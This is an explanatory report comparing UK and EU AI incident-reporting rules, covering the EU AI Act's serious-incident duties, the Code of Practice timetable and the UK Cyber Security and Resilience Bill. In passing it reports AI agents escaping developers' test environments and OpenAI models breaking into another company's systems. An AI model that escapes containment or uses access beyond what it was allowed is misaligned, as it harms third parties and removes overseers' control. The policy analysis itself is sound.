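# Reporting AI incidents and evaluating AI systems across the UK and the EU: how far the two regimes could be aligned

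## What it would mean for UK and EU AI reporting to work together

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of certain AI systems and models to report what it calls serious incidents. The UK has no such act. Its regulators deal with AI in the sectors they already oversee, such as medicine or finance, and a government institute tests the most advanced models, mostly by agreement with the companies that build them.

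Those companies sell much the same products in the UK and the EU. Suppose one firm supplies a program for ranking job applicants to employers in Leeds and Lyon, and an update starts pushing disabled applicants to the bottom of the list. The same fault affects both employers, and it has one cause and one repair. The firm has an EU duty to consider in the Lyon case, but in the Leeds case it has to work out whether any British regulator expects a report, which one, and in what form. The French and British authorities could each investigate without learning what the other had found.

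General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, widen the problem because other firms build them into their products, so a single flaw can turn up in a clinic's note-taking software and a bank's help desk at once. In 2026, AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little human supervision) broke out of developers' test environments. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts these breaches among the incidents that have damaged public trust.

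Interoperability means that two legal regimes can use each other's reports, data or assessments without having the same laws. How much interoperability the UK and the EU need for AI depends partly on how they want to use the reports.

### What the reports are for

*AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave the UK government three reasons to collect incident reports. The reports show how AI goes wrong in ordinary use, so that regulators can correct course. They allow a fast, coordinated response to a major failure, and afterwards an investigation of its root causes. They also give early warning of larger harms.

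Early warning often comes from the number of reports rather than from any one report. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and victims may just have become better at recognising when attackers use AI. Still, nobody could have seen the increase without one body collecting the reports.

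Aviation is the usual model. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that international rules require investigators to look into near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. In the United States, NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator can seldom use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

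Those American figures come from Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). They studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and doubt that the model carries over easily. When American railways copied it, 23 of some 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and guard their technical data, so the railway result seems the likelier precedent, at least for a purely voluntary scheme.

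Wei and Heim also distinguish between reporting systems that aim at learning and those that aim at accountability, meaning that somebody answers for the harm. This distinction matters for any link between two countries. Few systems do both, because fear of a fine stops people from volunteering what they know. Accountability can still bring results, though. One study they cite found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average.

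The European Commission says its reporting duty is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, discusses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring the EU's rules closer to aviation's by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. It calls aviation the most directly applicable of the analogies it considers. The Commission has moved slightly toward separating reporting from liability by saying that, for the most capable models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That falls well short of promising not to use the report in enforcement.

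### Incidents and near misses

If a hospital program recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse corrects it, the event is a near miss: it could have caused harm but did not. If nobody notices the same error and the patient dies, the event is an incident by any definition. Under the EU AI Act it is a serious incident, a category that covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

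Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim include near misses, but the AI Act does not. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions and found that the EU's requires harm to have already happened, as does the one published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

The case for collecting near misses is that they far outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. It is unknown whether AI follows the same pattern because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

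Gomez and colleagues give a second reason. They assessed ten AI incidents against criteria for deciding which ones deserve international attention. One was a database exposure on a platform for AI agents, which did little damage but could have done a great deal if someone had exploited it. An event like that would probably fall outside the EU definition. They consider it worse when the developer can see the dangerous act but never the result, as when a model helps a user towards a biological weapon. Waiting for confirmed harm makes little sense in such cases, and they point to the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox triggers notification, whatever happens next.

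The objection to requiring near-miss reports is that a threshold set too low overwhelms the authority with reports that may not be useful. Wei and Heim found that most industries therefore keep near-miss reporting voluntary and reserve legal duties for serious harm. That seems reasonable, but if one country collects near misses and another collects only harms, their records will overlap only in part, however well they cooperate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses explicit coverage of near misses as a separate criterion for judging national reporting systems, alongside a legal duty to report and formal arrangements for sharing reports.

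### Four degrees of alignment

Two regimes can align to four degrees, each of which asks more of them than the one before.

1. Shared definitions: both sides use the same words for the same events. Example: the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which any country may adopt.
2. A shared report format: a company fills in the same fields whichever authority it is writing to. Example: the OECD's common reporting framework, with which the Commission has sought to align its own approach.
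3. Exchange of reports between authorities: what one learns, the other can learn too. Example: a British regulator hears of a faulty scan-reading program and passes the report to its counterpart in Germany, where hospitals run the same software.
4. Acceptance of each other's reports, evaluations or compliance checks: one side treats the other's work as good enough for its own purposes. Example, from outside AI: the deal of November 2026 under which the EU and the UK would recognise each other's carbon allowances, the permits that polluters must hold.

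Definitions are only partly easy to align. The OECD meant its definitions to foster interoperability while leaving each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to address, so two countries could adopt the same vocabulary and still require reports of different events. The OECD and EU texts already differ in this way. Both list harm to health, infrastructure, rights, and property or the environment, but the OECD definition covers any injury, while the EU's requires death or serious harm.

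The EU's rights category also refers to obligations under Union law, so a British authority could not copy it word for word. It would have to refer to British equality or data protection law instead, and the two versions would diverge whenever either side amended its statutes. Sidhu and colleagues argue that such differences cause friction because a definition determines who owes what to whom, whereas authorities can sort incidents into different categories afterwards without much trouble.

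A common reporting format is easier to achieve, since either side can adopt one without a treaty. US cyber security lacks one. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies there have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and that the data are hard to combine.

Exchange raises a legal problem that the first two degrees avoid. An incident report can contain trade secrets, patients' details or a description of an unfixed security flaw. An authority that receives such a report in confidence generally needs an information gateway, a legal provision that allows it to pass the contents on. Existing UK-EU cooperation mostly stops short of sharing confidential reports. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a May 2024 arrangement between the Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to support the enforcement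 of their separate laws on online platforms. The planned joint training, expert dialogues and studies let officials share know-how, but do not involve handing over companies' files.

The UK has gone further with Canada, at least on paper. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information-sharing, with sensitive reporting going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EU is not a member, so that channel would not be a model for sharing reports with it.

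Acceptance, the fourth degree, covers three commitments of very different size. Accepting a report may mean no more than letting a company file once. Accepting an evaluation means relying on another government's test of a model, including its methods and its choice of what to test. Accepting a compliance check means letting a product onto the market based on somebody else's approval.

The carbon deal, which The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* reported as due to apply from 2028, shows that the two sides can agree to recognise each other's instruments. Model evaluations are harder to recognise in this way because, unlike carbon allowances, they are not standard units. Even the Canadian partnership covers only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, and standards that might one day make recognition possible.

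The steps are ordered by difficulty, but authorities need not take them in sequence. Officials who trust each other can exchange reports in any format, and often do in an emergency. Without common definitions, though, the recipient has to reinterpret every report by hand.

### The authorities on each side

In the EU, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Makers of the most capable ones, which the EU AI Act classes as models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, supervise high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or medical devices. Each of the 27 member states has its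 own arrangements for these authorities.

The UK divides the work differently. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. The government moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The NCSC receives reports of cyber attacks and helps organisations respond. Legal power over companies lies mainly with sector regulators, including Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines and medical devices regulator. A cyber security bill that now contains a clause on AI agents would change some of these arrangements. For now, Burnham's call for developers to be "quick to report incidents", in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is only a request.

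The AI Office has no exact British counterpart. AISI knows the same models, and according to Niestadt the two bodies already collaborate on AI safety internationally. But the Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the UK's regime. The sector regulators do have powers, but each sees only its own sector.

The mismatch creates a problem for the third degree. Wei and Heim found that people report more freely to bodies that cannot punish them. A developer might tell AISI about a near miss for that reason, but keep quiet if AISI could pass the report to the AI Office, which can seek fines. Sharing reports without limiting how the recipient uses them could leave both sides knowing less than before.

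### The relationship since Brexit

Until the end of 2020, the UK applied EU product law, its authorities used the EU's shared databases and alert systems for dangerous goods, and a compliance check by an approved British body was valid across the single market. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and those arrangements lapsed for Great Britain when the transition period ended eleven months later. The AI Act came afterwards, so the UK and the EU never had a shared system for AI incidents, although the lapsed arrangements would have produced one.

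Three agreements govern relations between the UK and the EU. The Withdrawal Agreement set the terms of the UK's departure, and the Windsor Framework, which modifies it, keeps Northern Ireland within many EU rules on goods. The broadest is the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, in force since 2021. Niestadt's briefing lists the parts relevant to digital policy: each side's "right to regulate" in its own territory, commitments on cross-border data flows, regular cyber dialogues, and a joint committee on digital trade. It does not mention AI incident reports. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its data adequacy decisions, which let personal data, including any in an incident report, move freely between the European Economic Area and the UK until the end of 2031.

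The agreement required a review after five years, and leaders reported the outcome at their summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) finds that the agreement "functions effectively", apart from certain barriers. It also announces an EU-UK Digital Partnership. *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, a commentary by the British technology trade body techUK, says the partnership's areas "could cover" AI security and safety, and expects a launch early in 2027.

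The phrase "could cover" commits neither side to anything on AI. Six days after the summit, the government introduced a bill to put the summit's agreements into UK law, which the Cabinet Office's *European Partnership Bill* (2026) explains. Burnham had already described the package as "probably the limit of what we can achieve in this parliament", according to The Brussels Times' *EU remains open to closest possible ties with UK, says Costa*.

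## How serious AI incidents are reported in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Article 55 requires the same of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work.

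The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025. The status of Article 73 is less clear, because in July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amendments appear to leave Article 73 formally in force but not yet binding on anyone.

### The legal definition

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49). When an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident, the event counts as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of four results. In the wording that Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, they are, in substance:

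- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A system can have an incident or malfunction without breaking down. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. These cover a lot for a technology whose accuracy varies from day to day, so whether an incident counts as serious depends mostly on whether it led to one of the four results. The word "indirectly" widens the definition further. If a scan-reading program misses a tumour and a doctor who relies on it sends the patient home, the program harmed the patient only through the doctor's decision, but the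 case still seems to fit.

Limb (b) covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If an AI error cut power to a city for a day and engineers then restored it, the disruption would, on a plain reading, be serious but reversible, so limb (b) would not cover it. If someone died during the blackout, limb (a) would cover the incident. Limb (b) also has the shortest reporting deadline, so a provider may have two days to decide whether the damage is permanent.

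Limb (c) is the only one with no threshold of seriousness. A program's rejection of a single job applicant in breach of EU equality law could require a report. But to know that it must report, the provider has to conclude that somebody has broken the law, and the lawbreaker may well be the provider itself or its customer. Few companies will quickly reach that conclusion about themselves. Deaths are much harder to overlook, so reports under limb (c) may well be the least complete.

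### From the incident to the report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the time limits for reporting. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The 15-day limit stops a provider from delaying its report by investigating slowly.

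Article 73 does not spell out when a firm becomes aware of an incident, which is when the 15 days for reporting it begin. Suppose a hospital patient dies and the staff begin to suspect the dosing software three weeks later. If the 15 days run from the death, the provider has missed the deadline before anyone suspects its software. If they run from proof that the software was to blame, the limit has no effect, because the provider must already report immediately at that point. The sensible reading is that the 15 days start when the firm knows of the harm and has some reason to connect it with the system. Article 73 also lets the deployer's awareness start the 15 days "where applicable", so a provider could lose some of that time if a customer knows of the incident but does not tell it.

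Two kinds of case have shorter limits. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal relationship between the system and the death, and within 10 days of becoming aware at the latest. For a disruption of critical infrastructure under limb (b), or for a "widespread infringement", the limit is two days. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. For example, the provider of the program that ranks job applicants would have 15 days to report a discriminatory update that reached only employers in Lyon, but might have two if the update also reached employers in Milan, Warsaw and Madrid. A provider that cannot gather the facts in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

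The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so an incident in four countries requires four reports. Each authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. In a case under limb (c), it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The authority must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. A British regulator wanting an overview of AI incidents across the EU could therefore, in principle, ask the Commission instead of authorities in all 27 member states.

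After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and inform them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This constrains software providers because the usual response to a fault is to patch it, which can destroy the evidence. In practice, a provider would need to keep a copy of the faulty version.

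Some sectors have narrower reporting duties under the AI Act. Makers of medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices already report harm under EU device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses if other EU legislation already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but it also keeps deaths involving these systems out of the AI Act's records. Anyone looking for deaths linked to AI diagnostic tools would have to search the medical device files, where the AI component may be hard to identify.

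The omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed where some providers send their reports. Reports go to the AI Office if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The same is true of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first rule has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, product safety and much of finance and policing, where reports still go to national authorities. When the AI Office receives a report, it must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be the country where the harm happened. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland builds a hiring tool on its own model, and the tool discriminates against applicants in Poland,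 the AI Office informs the Irish authority rather than the Polish one.

The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary regime. By August 2028, the Commission must write equivalents of several high-risk duties, including incident reporting under Article 73, into machinery law. Makers of AI-controlled industrial machines will therefore report incidents under that law instead of the Act.

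### The draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September and held a consultation until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system (OlarteMoure, *How to report serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft guidance covers only high-risk systems and does not address the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025).

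*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that an incident involves one system, one occurrence and one cause. One of its examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit coordination, though no single program had failed. Another is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems set each other off and wiped nearly a trillion dollars from share prices within minutes. The paper argues that the guidance should recognise that harm can come from the interaction of several systems.

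They are right about the risk, but the guidance can fix only part of it. The Act already covers indirect causes, and nothing in Article 73 requires a system to be the sole cause. The Commission could therefore tell every provider whose system probably contributed to report separately. The fuel example is different because higher prices do not obviously fall under any of the four categories in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and guidance cannot add a fifth.

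The other weakness is that the reporting duty depends on the word "serious", which appears in three of the four limbs of the definition. Article 3(49) sets no threshold for it, such as days of hospital treatment or euros of damage. Two companies with the same facts could therefore disagree in good faith about whether they must report.

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version of the European Commission's draft guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the omnibus, still listed the guidance as under preparation. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Some national authorities have acted on their own. Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's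 *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes. A Spanish guide and an unfinished Commission draft are an awkward basis for a British firm selling into several member states, or for a British regulator hoping to copy the EU's approach.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The adopted text of the omnibus does not postpone the rules on high-risk systems as uniformly as many summaries suggest. The law firm Pinsent Masons, for example, counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers had agreed to delay.

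The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the omnibus did not change its starting date, which remains the Act's general one of 2 August 2026.

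The change in wording arguably shows that the lawmakers meant to leave reporting alone. Article 113 of the original EU AI Act, which sets the timetable, postponed the classification of AI in regulated products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include reporting. The new wording drops that phrase and names only the three sections.

Two other provisions are stronger evidence for the opposite reading. First, Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Second, the new Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed date from the whole regulation, not just Chapter III, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. These systems include every recruitment program on sale today and every one launched before 2 December 2027.

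Article 73 therefore seems to be in force without yet requiring anyone to report incidents. Compulsory reporting should begin in December 2027 at the earliest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A court could read the text differently, and the final guidance would have been the obvious place to settle the point. For now, the firm that supplies its ranking program in Leeds and Lyon probably has no duty under Article 73 to report the fault in Lyon either.

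The exemption for older systems may outlast the delay by years. The omnibus applies it to a type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling others of the same design without new obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that a hiring system on the market before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its maker substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole. The exemption's reach depends on what authorities treat as a significant change. AI software changes often, so a strict authority could bring most products under the Act within a few updates, while a lenient one could leave them outside until their makers retire them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2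 August 2030 in any case.

The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that only nine of the 27 had fully designated theirs by June 2026. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One benefit of fixed dates for the UK is that it has about a year in which it could match its definitions and forms to the EU's before the first compulsory report on a high-risk system arrives.

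### Reports on the most capable models

The second channel is already operating. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act does not set deadlines in days. Those are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission, concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

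act legal sets out the timetable. A company sends a first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. It then updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. For infrastructure failures and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The limits largely follow those of Article 73:

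| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
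| Follow-up | Completed report if the first was incomplete; no fixed date | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The important difference is the Code's five-day category, which covers the theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Their theft is among the worst things that could happen to an AI company, but it does not by itself kill anyone, stop a power station or breach fundamental rights. A lawyer could therefore argue that it is not a serious incident under Article 3(49) until somebody misuses the stolen model. The Code closes that gap, but only for companies that have signed it.

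OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes the reporting timetable, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign still has the Article 55 duty and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. It can, however, argue about how many days "without undue delay" allows. According to the preamble to the EU's omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so a company can follow the Code and still be found to have broken the Act.

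Companies report serious incidents using a form that the Commission published on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the form's fields match the information to be reported under the Code. The EU's template for its other reporting channel is still a draft. A British authority that wanted a compatible form for reports from model developers would do better to start from the form already in use.

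At least one company, OpenAI, has used this route. In July 2026 it told the AI Office that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Part of the uncertainty comes from an exemption for AI that companies develop solely for scientific research.

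### What the Commission can do about silence

Providers could not be fined for breaching the Article 55 duty in its first year, because the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine model providers until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these powers, which cover every provider of a general-purpose model, not only those that must report incidents.

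The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies about their training data, and a separate set to model developers about safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. One subject was how developers monitor their models after release. This matters for reporting because a developer that does not monitor its model in use will seldom become aware of an incident, so the deadline for reporting it will not start to run. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. By late November the Commission had also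 questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Besides companies' own reports, the AI Office can draw on three channels described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees and contractors of model providers can send tips anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider has broken its obligations. Members of the public can use a complaints form, but they must identify themselves, and the form does not cover the duties of model providers. The anonymous inbox is probably the most valuable channel for incidents inside a laboratory, since only insiders are likely to know about them.

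Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam told the same outlet that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine, which seems plausible for a company that earns its revenue from one or two models.

Penalties for failing to report under Article 73 are less uniform because the Act's list of finable breaches by companies omits that article, leaving member states to set them. The omnibus made an exception for systems that the AI Office supervises, for which the Office can fine a company up to the same €15 million or 3% for breaching any applicable provision. The Office can also inspect premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

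The AI Office may use information it collects through these supervisory powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation", a limit that directly affects cooperation with the UK. Reports that companies file on their own initiative come in under a different article. But if the AI Office's inspectors found evidence of a fault that also affected British users, the office would need an information gateway to pass it to the UK, and helping a British regulator enforce British law is not obviously a purpose of the AI Act.

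## How AI incidents are reported in the UK

No UK law requires AI developers, as such, to report failures of their systems. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, the company had to consider whether EU law required it to report the incident, but the UK had no equivalent duty. UK reporting duties depend on who suffered the failure and what it damaged. They usually fall on the organisation using the AI, which may know little about how it works.

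The government's position is that much of the necessary law already exists. In a written answer that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, the minister Baroness Lloyd listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the rules that already apply to AI. However, a rule can apply to an AI system without requiring anyone to report its failures. For example, an employer whose software ranks disabled applicants at the bottom may well be breaching the Equality Act 2010, but the Act does not require the employer or its supplier to tell the equality regulator.

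### Duties that already cover some AI failures

Five existing duties cover most of the AI failures that must be reported in the UK, and these duties apply to incidents whether or not AI was involved.

| Duty | Who reports | Time limit | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and some digital services | 72 hours | An agent deletes files and takes a hospital's records offline |
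| Data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours | A bank's chatbot shows one customer another's account |
| Medical device rules | The manufacturer | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A scan-reading program misses tumours |
| Workplace injury rules | Usually the employer | Deaths at once, with a full report within 10 days | A warehouse robot crushes a worker |
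| Financial Conduct Authority principles | Authorised financial firms | No fixed number of days | A lending program wrongly refuses thousands of loans |

The NIS Regulations cover disruption from equipment failure, human error and power cuts as well as hacking, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, a guide to the changes now before Parliament. An AI agent that wipes a hospital's servers by mistake could therefore cause a reportable incident. The test is whether the systems keep running securely. If a triage program does so but sends the wrong patients home, the NIS Regulations do not apply, although the medical device rules might.

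Data protection law has a similar limit, since its duty to report covers only security breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data. A program's false and damaging conclusion about someone may break other parts of that law, but nobody has to report it because it is not a security breach.

Some of the failures that most worry governments fall outside all five duties. Examples include a general chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, a model giving a user serious help with a biological weapon, and the theft of a model's weights, which the EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report. An AI agent could also break into a company that no cyber regulator oversees, and no cyber regulator oversees much of the economy. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, Miller recalls that cyber attacks cost Marks & Spencer around £300 million in profit and shut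 Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month. Retail and car-making are not NIS sectors, so if an AI agent did the same damage to either company, the NIS Regulations would not require a report. Data protection law would require one only if the agent had also compromised personal data.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the NIS Regulations, which the UK made to implement an EU directive. The EU has since replaced that directive with a broader one, NIS2. The law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the UK does not have to follow NIS2, and that the Bill is narrower in scope and less prescriptive about security measures than NIS2.

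Twelve regulators enforce the existing regulations, each in its own sector. The Bill would add these groups to the organisations they oversee:

- Data centres with an IT load of at least one megawatt, or ten if a company runs the centre only for itself.
- Medium and large managed service providers, which run IT or security for other organisations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, would supervise them.
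- Large load controllers, which manage the electricity flowing to and from smart appliances. A minister told the Lords in July, in a debate that Westminster Brief records, that the electricity grid needed this protection.
- Critical suppliers, which a regulator can designate one by one.

A firm's nationality makes no difference if it provides the service in the UK. An American company with a data centre in Slough would have the same duties as a British one.

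Once the Bill is in force, a regulated firm would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send a full report within 72 hours. According to Felix's *Building a resilient nation*, firms would also have to notify customers of significant incidents, and the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of global turnover. The two time limits match those of NIS2, so a company running data centres in Britain and Ireland could follow one timetable for both. UK and EU rules on cyber incidents are already close, largely because both started from the same directive.

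The Bill also sets a lower threshold for reporting than the EU AI Act, which covers disruption of infrastructure only if it is irreversible. The Bill's reporting duty depends on how significant the impact is or is likely to be, so an electricity company whose AI error blacked out a city for a day would have to report it within 24 hours. An electricity company in the EU would also have to report the blackout, but as a cyber incident under NIS2. Anyone compiling a record of AI failures in the UK or the EU would then have to find the case among ordinary network faults.

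The Bill does not cover government departments. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption that turned out to be a cyber attack, and Burnham told MPs three days later that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that ministers plan an amendment requiring a review of whether government services should come under the new rules. The amendment would not itself bring departments under those rules, so the DWP, one of the country's largest holders of personal data, would remain outside them for now.

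The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026; ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, published around 1 December, called it "upcoming". The Bill passed through a Commons committee in February and had reached the Lords by July. The Lords agreed the clause on AI agents on 26 October, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The remaining step is for the two Houses to agree on a single text.

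### The clause on AI agents

The Bill at first contained no provisions specific to AI. On 5 February, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, tried to add a question to the clause on incident reports about whether a machine-learning system had played a material part in a type of failure new to the sector. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces his amendment. Five months later, parliamentarians were still complaining of an "AI-shaped hole", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026).

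That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Miller says people widely see the break-in as the reason the Lords added agents to the Bill. On 12 October the government announced that it would explore stronger protections, and on 19 October it tabled its own amendment.

The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to understand how such incidents occur and stop them from happening again. The government would consult industry and make secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers write under powers in an act, before the arrangements took full effect. (The same set of commitments limits which countries can receive information.)

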